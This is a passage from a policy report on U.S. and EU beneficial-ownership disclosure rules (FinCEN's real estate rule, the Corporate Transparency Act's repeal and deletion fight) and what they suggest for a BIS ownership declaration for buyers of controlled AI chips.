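In August 2024, FinCEN adopted a permanent nationwide rule to replace the local orders. Professionals involved in a sale would have to report any home transferred without a loan to a company or trust, whatever the price, with exceptions such as inheritance and divorce. FinCEN postponed the reporting duty until 1 March 2026 and renewed the old orders until the day before, according to *FinCEN Renews Geographic Targeting Orders* (2025) by ALTA, the title insurers' trade association.

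The duty lasted less than three weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the rule down on 19 March in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026). The law lets FinCEN demand reports of "any suspicious transaction", and FinCEN had argued that all these purchases were suspicious as a category. It cited a newer figure of 42 percent for the overlap with bank reports. The judge replied that banks may report too many people, and that the figure came only from areas FinCEN had picked because it was already worried about them. He also accepted that people have ordinary reasons to buy a house through a company and to avoid loan interest.

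A federal court in Florida had upheld the same rule a month earlier. According to the law firm Katten, the court accepted FinCEN's reasoning about suspicious purchases and found further support in another part of the law, which the Texas judge thought covered only procedures. Both cases are now on appeal. FinCEN appealed the Texas ruling on 11 May, Greenberg Traurig reports. In August it argued that the judge had misread the law, according to MLex's *US judge 'misapplied' statutory interpretation in real estate rule, FinCEN says* (2026). Business groups also opposed the rule in the Florida appeal, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Fidelity National Financial Inc. v. Bessent* (2026).

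As of early December 2026, the rule was not in effect and title companies did not have to file. ALTA's *The FinCEN Rule in Limbo* estimates that the Texas appeal will take eight to 12 months and that any Supreme Court decision would probably not arrive before spring 2028. Even if FinCEN wins, nobody will have to report the sales that closed in the meantime, so it will not get the names from those sales. FinCEN could issue new targeting orders while it waits, because a separate law allows them and the Texas ruling does not affect that law.

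Adding an ownership question to the licence application would be legally safer for BIS than requiring a new report on sales that need no licence. BIS already demands details of every sale that needs a licence, whether or not the sale looks suspicious. Grunewald and Fist think BIS already has the power to require reports of large chip transfers, but FinCEN was also confident of its powers. A rule that covers every buyer would be safer with explicit authority from Congress.

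The cost of reporting is disputed. FinCEN expected its real estate rule to produce 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year and to cost $428 million to $690 million in the first year, or very roughly $680 per report. MLex's *US real estate rule far less burdensome than anticipated, compliance firm says* reports that a compliance firm has since found the burden to be far lower. Such firms may have an interest in keeping rules in place, and the finding is based on only three weeks. But even $680 would be trivial compared with the price of an eight-chip server.

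### Who may see the names

The European Union went furthest towards open registers, with a 2018 directive that required member states to let any member of the public see who owned a company. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in two cases from Luxembourg. It held that open access seriously interfered with owners' rights to private life and to the protection of their personal data. Anyone could look up an owner's wealth and investments out of curiosity, and once they had copied the data, the owner had little protection against abuse.

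The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify some interference, but not that the whole public needed access for that purpose. The European Commission had argued that it was hard to define who had a "legitimate interest" in the data, and the court answered that this did not justify giving everyone access. It added that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering do have such an interest. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries closed their registers to the public within days of the ruling.

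A 2024 directive wrote this compromise into law, and member states had until July 2026 to apply the access rules. Authorities and businesses with anti-money-laundering duties can see the names, as can journalists, researchers and campaigners who work on money laundering. Someone about to do business with a company can also see them to check that the deal has no link to money laundering. An exporter checking a European holding company above Tembusu might qualify this way, though it would have to explain why chip diversion counts as such a link.

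The ruling would not stop BIS from collecting names, because it concerned only public access. It does support keeping a chip database closed, especially one that holds passport copies. But if only BIS could see the declarations, its overstretched staff would have to find the errors themselves. In Britain, outsiders found the toddlers and the man from Heaven because they could search the register.

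### Which rules changed behaviour

| Rule | Who checked the name? | Did the buyer need it to go ahead? | Was it public? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rules for firms that sell shell companies | The firm | Yes, if the firm obeyed | No | No improvement in ten years |
| Scottish limited partnerships | Nobody, at first | Yes, to register | Yes | New registrations fell by over 70 percent |
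| Foreign owners of British property | A regulated professional | Yes | Yes | Purchases from tax havens fell relative to others |
| American targeting orders | No clear method | The report came after the sale | No | No measurable change |

In both British cases where behaviour changed, people had to give the owner's name to a government office before they could get what they wanted. This is the strongest hint in the evidence that an ownership question should go on the licence application rather than in a report weeks later. Independent checking may have helped with property, but registrations of Scottish partnerships collapsed without it. The effect of penalties is harder to assess. They existed on paper nearly everywhere, and the American experience suggests that people ignore them if they never hear of anyone paying.

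Four rules are too few to separate the effects of these features. Both British registers were also public, so buyers may have feared journalists more than officials. If so, a confidential BIS filing would have less effect than the British figures suggest.

A rule that works on property may also work less well on chips because smugglers need a stand-in for less time. A launderer who buys a £10 million house in a friend's name has to trust the friend for years, because the friend could sell it or lose it in a divorce. Mr Zhao needs his clerk's name only until the servers leave Singapore, perhaps a few weeks later, so stand-ins should be cheaper and safer for chip smugglers. And investigators can still seize a house if they learn the owner's name five years later, whereas servers in Shenzhen are out of their reach.

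Other differences favour the chip filing. A launderer can avoid the rules for London flats by buying gold, paintings or a flat in Dubai. Someone who needs H200s has far fewer substitutes, though he could still order through another country. BIS would also have fewer names to check, since it receives far fewer licence applications a year than the reports FinCEN expected on homes.

BIS could find out more by introducing the ownership question in stages, as FinCEN did by accident when it added counties to its orders. It might start with buyers in Malaysia and Thailand and add Singapore and Indonesia six months later. BIS would learn little from counting chip orders, for the same reason the American study was inconclusive about small effects. It would do better to inspect a random sample of buyers in all four countries and compare how often servers were missing.

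## What the Corporate Transparency Act teaches

The Corporate Transparency Act ordered most small companies in the United States to tell FinCEN who owned them. FinCEN expected more than 32 million reports in one year, compared with the about 24,000 it received in three and a half years under its orders on cash purchases of homes. The Act's reports might have given BIS a list of the owners of American chip buyers. But the Act never applied to foreign companies that had not registered in the United States, such as Tembusu, and FinCEN has since exempted American companies and plans to delete their reports.

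### From the veto to the repeal

Congress put the Act into the annual defence bill, which President Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons. Congress completed its override on 1 January 2021, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* recounts. FinCEN issued the reporting rule on 30 September 2022 and began taking reports on 1 January 2024. Companies formed before 2024 had a year to file, those formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30 days.

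Businesses had already begun to sue. In March 2024 a federal court in Alabama held the Act unconstitutional, but blocked it only for the group that had brought the case. That September an Oregon judge refused to block it, because he thought the business owners who had sued were unlikely to win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Survives Early Enforcement Challenge* (2024). Two Texas courts then stopped the reporting duty nationwide. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) gives the sequence:

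- On 3 December 2024, a court in Sherman, Texas, blocked the Act and its deadlines.
- On 7 January 2025, a court in Tyler, Texas, issued a similar order.
- On 23 January, the Supreme Court suspended the Sherman order, but the Tyler order still stood.
- On 18 February, the Tyler court suspended its own order, and FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March for most companies.
- On 2 March, Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or American companies.
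- On 26 March, FinCEN published an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States.

Most of the companies that had to report were older than the rule and never faced a deadline that the government was both able and willing to enforce. Courts blocked the original deadline, and Treasury gave up enforcement 19 days before the new one.

FinCEN announced a final rule making the exemptions permanent on 11 August 2026, and it took effect three days later. Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026) points out that a future administration could take a different approach. A major rule normally has to wait 60 days before taking effect, which gives Congress time to object. FinCEN claimed an exception. GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) concluded that the exception did not apply, but the 60 days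 have since passed.

The Act itself survived in court. In December 2025 a federal appeals court reversed the Alabama decision, holding that Congress could pass the Act under its power over commerce and that the Act did not on its face violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear the issue, arguing that regulating companies is a matter for the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). The justices turned down two petitions on the first day of their 2026 term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

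### What companies had to report

The reporting duty covered companies created by filing a document with a US state or tribal office, and foreign companies that had filed such a document to do business in a state. A company had to report everyone who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it or had "substantial control" over it. FinCEN's rule treated all senior officers as having substantial control, along with anyone who could appoint or remove them or most of the board, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions.

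Ms Ong, who appoints the directors of Tembusu but owns no shares, would have counted as a beneficial owner under the Act if Tembusu had been an American company. The test was broad enough that nearly every company would have had somebody to name. The Center for Individual Rights, a legal group that challenged the Act in Oregon and Texas, complained that it was vague.

For each person, the company gave a name, date of birth, address and identity-document number, and attached an image of the document. It certified that the report was true and complete, and had 30 days to report any later change. A wilful lie was punishable by up to two years in prison.

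Congress exempted 23 kinds of company, mostly ones that other agencies already supervised, such as banks, insurers and companies listed on a stock exchange. The exemptions also covered large operating companies, defined as those with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in annual US sales.

FinCEN kept the database closed to the public, and exporters had no right to search it when checking a customer. Federal agencies could use it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement, so BIS's investigators would probably have qualified. Banks needed the customer's consent, and foreign investigators had to ask through an American agency. State and local investigators faced extra conditions. When FinCEN proposed its access rules, 42 attorneys general objected that the rules would impede their investigations, according to the National Association of Attorneys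 General's *Coalition of Attorneys General Urge Federal Treasury Bureau*.

FinCEN estimated that a first report would take 90 minutes for a company with a simple structure and 650 minutes, or nearly 11 hours, for one with a complex structure. It expected first reports to cost companies $21.7 billion in the first year, or about $670 for each of the 32.6 million companies it thought the rule covered. In each later year, it expected new companies' first reports to cost $3.3 billion and updates to cost $2.3 billion.

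FinCEN estimated that companies had incurred about 40 percent of the first-year costs by the end of 2024. If the companies that filed early were typical, FinCEN had received roughly 13 million reports by then.

### Why Treasury exempted American companies

The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree in writing. The Treasury Secretary must first determine that reports from those companies would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" against money laundering and other crimes. As Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent made that determination for every company formed in the United States.

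Bessent's main argument was about the burden of reporting. Most of the companies were small businesses, and the vast majority of their owners had done nothing wrong. FinCEN estimated the savings at about $9 billion and 91.5 million hours a year. Announcing the final rule, Bessent said that it removed the burden "without compromising our national security", according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Business groups had asked him to end the requirement. In a January letter published by AmericanHort (2026), a trade association for the plant industry, they also urged him to purge the reports that American companies had already filed.

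The argument about usefulness is much weaker. FinCEN acknowledged in the interim rule that it had been unable to do the analysis needed to estimate the reports' value, and that its earlier estimates were "partially speculative". It also acknowledged that Treasury's 2022 risk assessment had identified the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness in American defences against money laundering. The database was 15 months old and less than half full when FinCEN made this judgment. The repeal therefore gives little reason to think that owners' names are useless to investigators. Supporters of the Act also have few results to cite, because the database never filled up.

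Treasury also relied on banks, which still have to ask a company for its owners when it opens an account. But FinCEN loosened those checks in February 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank now has to ask only when a customer first opens an account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier answer, or when its own risk procedures call for it. On 17 November FinCEN proposed to write this kind of relief into its rules for banks, according to a Treasury release carried by Newsroom America. Each bank also keeps its own files, so if six American companies with one hidden owner used six banks, BIS would have no single place to search for that owner.

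Treasury kept the reporting duty for foreign companies registered in a state, arguing that they posed a greater risk and that the burden on them mattered less. In support, FinCEN noted that Congress had denied some exemptions to companies with foreign owners. For example, a dormant company was exempt only if no foreigner owned any part of it.

That evidence does not fit the rule, because Congress was worried about foreign owners, while FinCEN's exemption depends on where a company was formed. A Delaware company owned entirely by someone in Shenzhen is exempt even if it trades actively. Congress would have made that company report even if it were dormant. Treasury could have exempted only companies owned entirely by Americans. Ownership would have been harder to check than place of formation, but the narrower exemption would have kept the reporting duty for many of the companies that matter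 most to export control.

### The fight over the deletion

On 27 October 2026, 21 attorneys general sued to overturn the final rule. They argue that FinCEN gave no reasonable explanation for it, skipped required steps and did not properly consult the two officials whose agreement it needed, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). In the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026), Oregon attorney general Dan Rayfield, a co-leader of the case, said the rule hurts state investigators who are trying to trace money. The coalition includes Delaware and Nevada, two of the states best known for letting people form companies without saying who owns them.

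The states count 99.9 percent of businesses as exempt, which agrees with FinCEN's figures. FinCEN expects about 28,000 companies to report under the final rule, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). That is fewer than one in a thousand of the original 32.6 million.

The deletion is harder to reverse than the exemption. FinCEN plans to search the database once and delete information about American companies and anyone it reasonably believes is a US person, for instance because the report included a US driving licence. This search will not cover information about US persons filed after 10 February 2027, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues' *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies*. The attorneys general warn that FinCEN may destroy evidence of unsolved crimes. They have asked the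 court to stop the deletion while the case continues, but it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

The Act seems to forbid this. It requires FinCEN to keep the ownership information for at least five years after a reporting company comes to an end, as the blogger davidlopezkurtz points out in *Shall Be Maintained*. FinCEN could answer that the clause protects only information the Act requires from "reporting companies", and that American companies are no longer reporting companies. But they were when they filed, so the states' reading is more natural.

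### How the Act would have treated chip buyers

The table shows how the Act applied to several kinds of buyer, assuming that no other exemption covered them.

| Buyer | Under the 2024 rule | Since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tembusu, a Singapore company with no US registration | Not covered | Not covered |
| A Singapore company registered to do business in California | Had to name all its beneficial owners | Must name only those who are not US persons |
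| A small Florida company owned by someone in Shenzhen | Had to name all its beneficial owners | Exempt |
| A Florida electronics wholesaler with 30 staff, an office and $10 million in US sales | Exempt | Exempt |

The first row covers most of the companies that worry BIS in Southeast Asia. A Singapore company can buy from an American distributor by email, pay from a Singapore bank and collect the servers at Changi airport without registering in any US state. Even if Congress restored the original rule, FinCEN would learn nothing about Tembusu's owners.

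A foreign company in the second row must still file, but if all its owners are US persons, it leaves them out of the report. Foreign citizens who live in the United States can count as US persons. Mr Zhao could therefore use a cousin in California as his stand-in, and the company's report would name nobody. The report would still be false because the company is hiding Mr Zhao, but investigators would not have a stand-in to question or a passport number to compare with other filings.

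The third row describes companies like Janford, the Tampa front company. The Act covered such companies only briefly, and if Janford was older than 2024, it never had an enforceable deadline. Investigators could find its owners without the database. The Chinese-owned chip buyers in California are a better test, because BIS needed to know about their link to a blacklisted parent. But the 2024 rule might not have revealed that link either. It mainly required companies to name individuals, so a Californian subsidiary of a large Chinese group could have reported its own managers and left out the parent company, whose name BIS needs to apply the headquarters test.

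FinCEN's exemption opens a gap in BIS's rules. A smuggler could qualify for the November rule's exception for buyers with American parents by putting an American company at the top of the ownership chain. Under the original Act, BIS could have asked FinCEN who owned that company. FinCEN no longer collects that information and may soon delete what it already has.

BIS therefore could not ask for a FinCEN number in a chip filing and take the owners' names from the federal database. It would have to collect the names itself, from American buyers and parent companies as well as foreign ones.

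### A duty on millions of companies or on a few buyers

Treasury's case for repeal was that 32.6 million companies were doing paperwork so that investigators could find a small number of criminals. A chip filing would involve far fewer companies. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 for all controlled goods. If each had come from a different buyer with a complex structure, and each buyer had needed the full 650 minutes, the total would have been about 330,000 hours. That is less than half a percent of the hours FinCEN says the repeal saved each year. The November rule will increase the number of applications, but not nearly enough to bring the total close to FinCEN's figure.

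Even FinCEN's highest estimate of the cost of a first report, about $2,600, is less than 1 percent of the price of one eight-chip server, though the declaration sketched earlier requires more information than FinCEN's form did. Ordering controlled chips also gives the government a reason to ask about a company, whereas the Act fell most heavily on small businesses, such as plumbers and corner shops, that had done nothing to prompt such questions.

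Treasury's reasons for keeping the reporting requirement for foreign companies apply quite well to chip buyers. It thought foreign companies posed a greater risk, and that a company already filing a document to enter the American market could reasonably file another. A buyer of H200s in Singapore also poses a greater risk than the average company, and its seller already has to file an application. An administration could exempt 32 million small businesses and still ask chip buyers to disclose their owners without contradicting itself.

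Having fewer filers would not make the rule politically safe. Small businesses fought the Act because so many of them had to file. A chip filing would affect fewer companies, but they include some of the richest in the world and could hire good lobbyists. Foreign governments could also object. China had enough leverage to get the Affiliates Rule suspended, even though that rule required no filing from most buyers.

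A filing requirement for chip buyers would be easier to defend in court. The Corporate Transparency Act applied to companies merely because they existed, whether or not they bought or sold anything, and this gave its challengers their strongest arguments. A filing requirement attached to the sale of a controlled server would regulate commerce directly.

### A registry or a statement for one sale

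A standing registry covers companies that have never bought a chip. Suppose Mr Zhao owned a server reseller in Florida, a freight forwarder in New Jersey and a warehouse company in Texas. Under the original Act, a search for his name would have found all three. Declarations from chip buyers would reveal only the reseller, and BIS might miss the connection between the company that bought the servers and the one that moved them. Companies would also have had to keep their registry entries current between sales.

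But a company could open a bank account, rent an office and buy $10 million worth of servers without reporting to FinCEN, and FinCEN would have had to find it among the millions of others that were late. A buyer that refuses to complete a declaration for a licence application doesn't get its servers, so BIS can enforce the requirement without an investigation.

An ownership statement made for one sale is also easier to check than an entry in a general registry, and easier to prosecute if it is false. A licensing officer reads it next to the purchase order and can ask why a company with one employee and a new owner wants 20 servers. If the director lied, prosecutors can show that she lied to get a particular shipment. A false registry entry might go unchecked for years because no one has a reason to look at it.

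The statement goes out of date, so the sketched declaration requires the buyer to report changes within 30 days for as long as it keeps the chips. FinCEN imposed the same 30-day duty but had little means of finding out who ignored it. BIS is somewhat better able to detect unreported changes, because many data centres buy more chips later and it can compare the new declaration with the old one.

### Exemptions that a smuggler can use

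The exemption for large companies made sense when the target was money laundering through shell companies, since a shell has no staff. It makes less sense for front companies, which can have staff. The wholesaler in the last row of the table would be one if its owner were buying servers for someone in China. A chip rule that copied the exemption would exempt the buyers that look most legitimate.

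An exemption for American companies would be even easier to use, since Mr Zhao could form one within days. If only American-owned companies were exempt, he would need to find an American willing to lend a name, which would cost more but could be done. A listing on a recognised stock exchange is a much safer basis for an exemption. Getting listed takes years and costs millions, and BIS can confirm a listing in a minute without asking the buyer.

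Some exemptions would still be necessary, such as those in the sketched declaration for ordinary bank loans and listed companies. For each exemption, the drafters should ask how hard it would be for a smuggler to qualify and whether BIS could detect a false claim.

### How an agency undid the Act

Treasury exempted American companies from the Act 24 days after announcing that it would stop enforcing it against them. Congress had passed the Act with enough votes to override a veto, and an appeals court later upheld it, but the exemption clause let Treasury remove nearly all of its substance. The clause required two other officials to agree, which did little to slow the exemption because both worked for the same president.

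Some opponents of the Act also doubted that the repeal would last. The National Small Business Association asked the Supreme Court to strike the Act down because a future administration could otherwise revive it for American companies, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot* reports that the government replied that the new rule might leave the court nothing to decide.

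BIS could create a chip filing by regulation and could later remove it the same way. A duty written into a statute would last longer, but only if Congress kept the exemption clause narrow. For example, Congress could let BIS exempt individual buyers or low-risk groups but not every buyer in a country, and require it to publish evidence for each exemption. Writing the duty this way would also make a badly designed rule slower to fix, so Congress might prefer to have it expire after five years unless renewed.

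The filing should also have its own definitions. New York's law requiring limited liability companies to report their owners took effect on 1 January 2026. Its scope depends on the federal definitions, so it now requires reports only from companies formed outside the United States, as Debevoise explains. If a chip rule used the Corporate Transparency Act's definitions to decide who must file, FinCEN could narrow the rule without any action by BIS.

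The planned deletion also weakens the argument that even a short-lived rule would leave the government with names it could use later. A chip statute could prevent a similar deletion by starting the retention period on the date of each filing, regardless of later changes in the buyer's legal status. If investigators found a rack of servers in Shenzhen four years after the sale, the declaration would still be on file, even if BIS had stopped asking for new ones.
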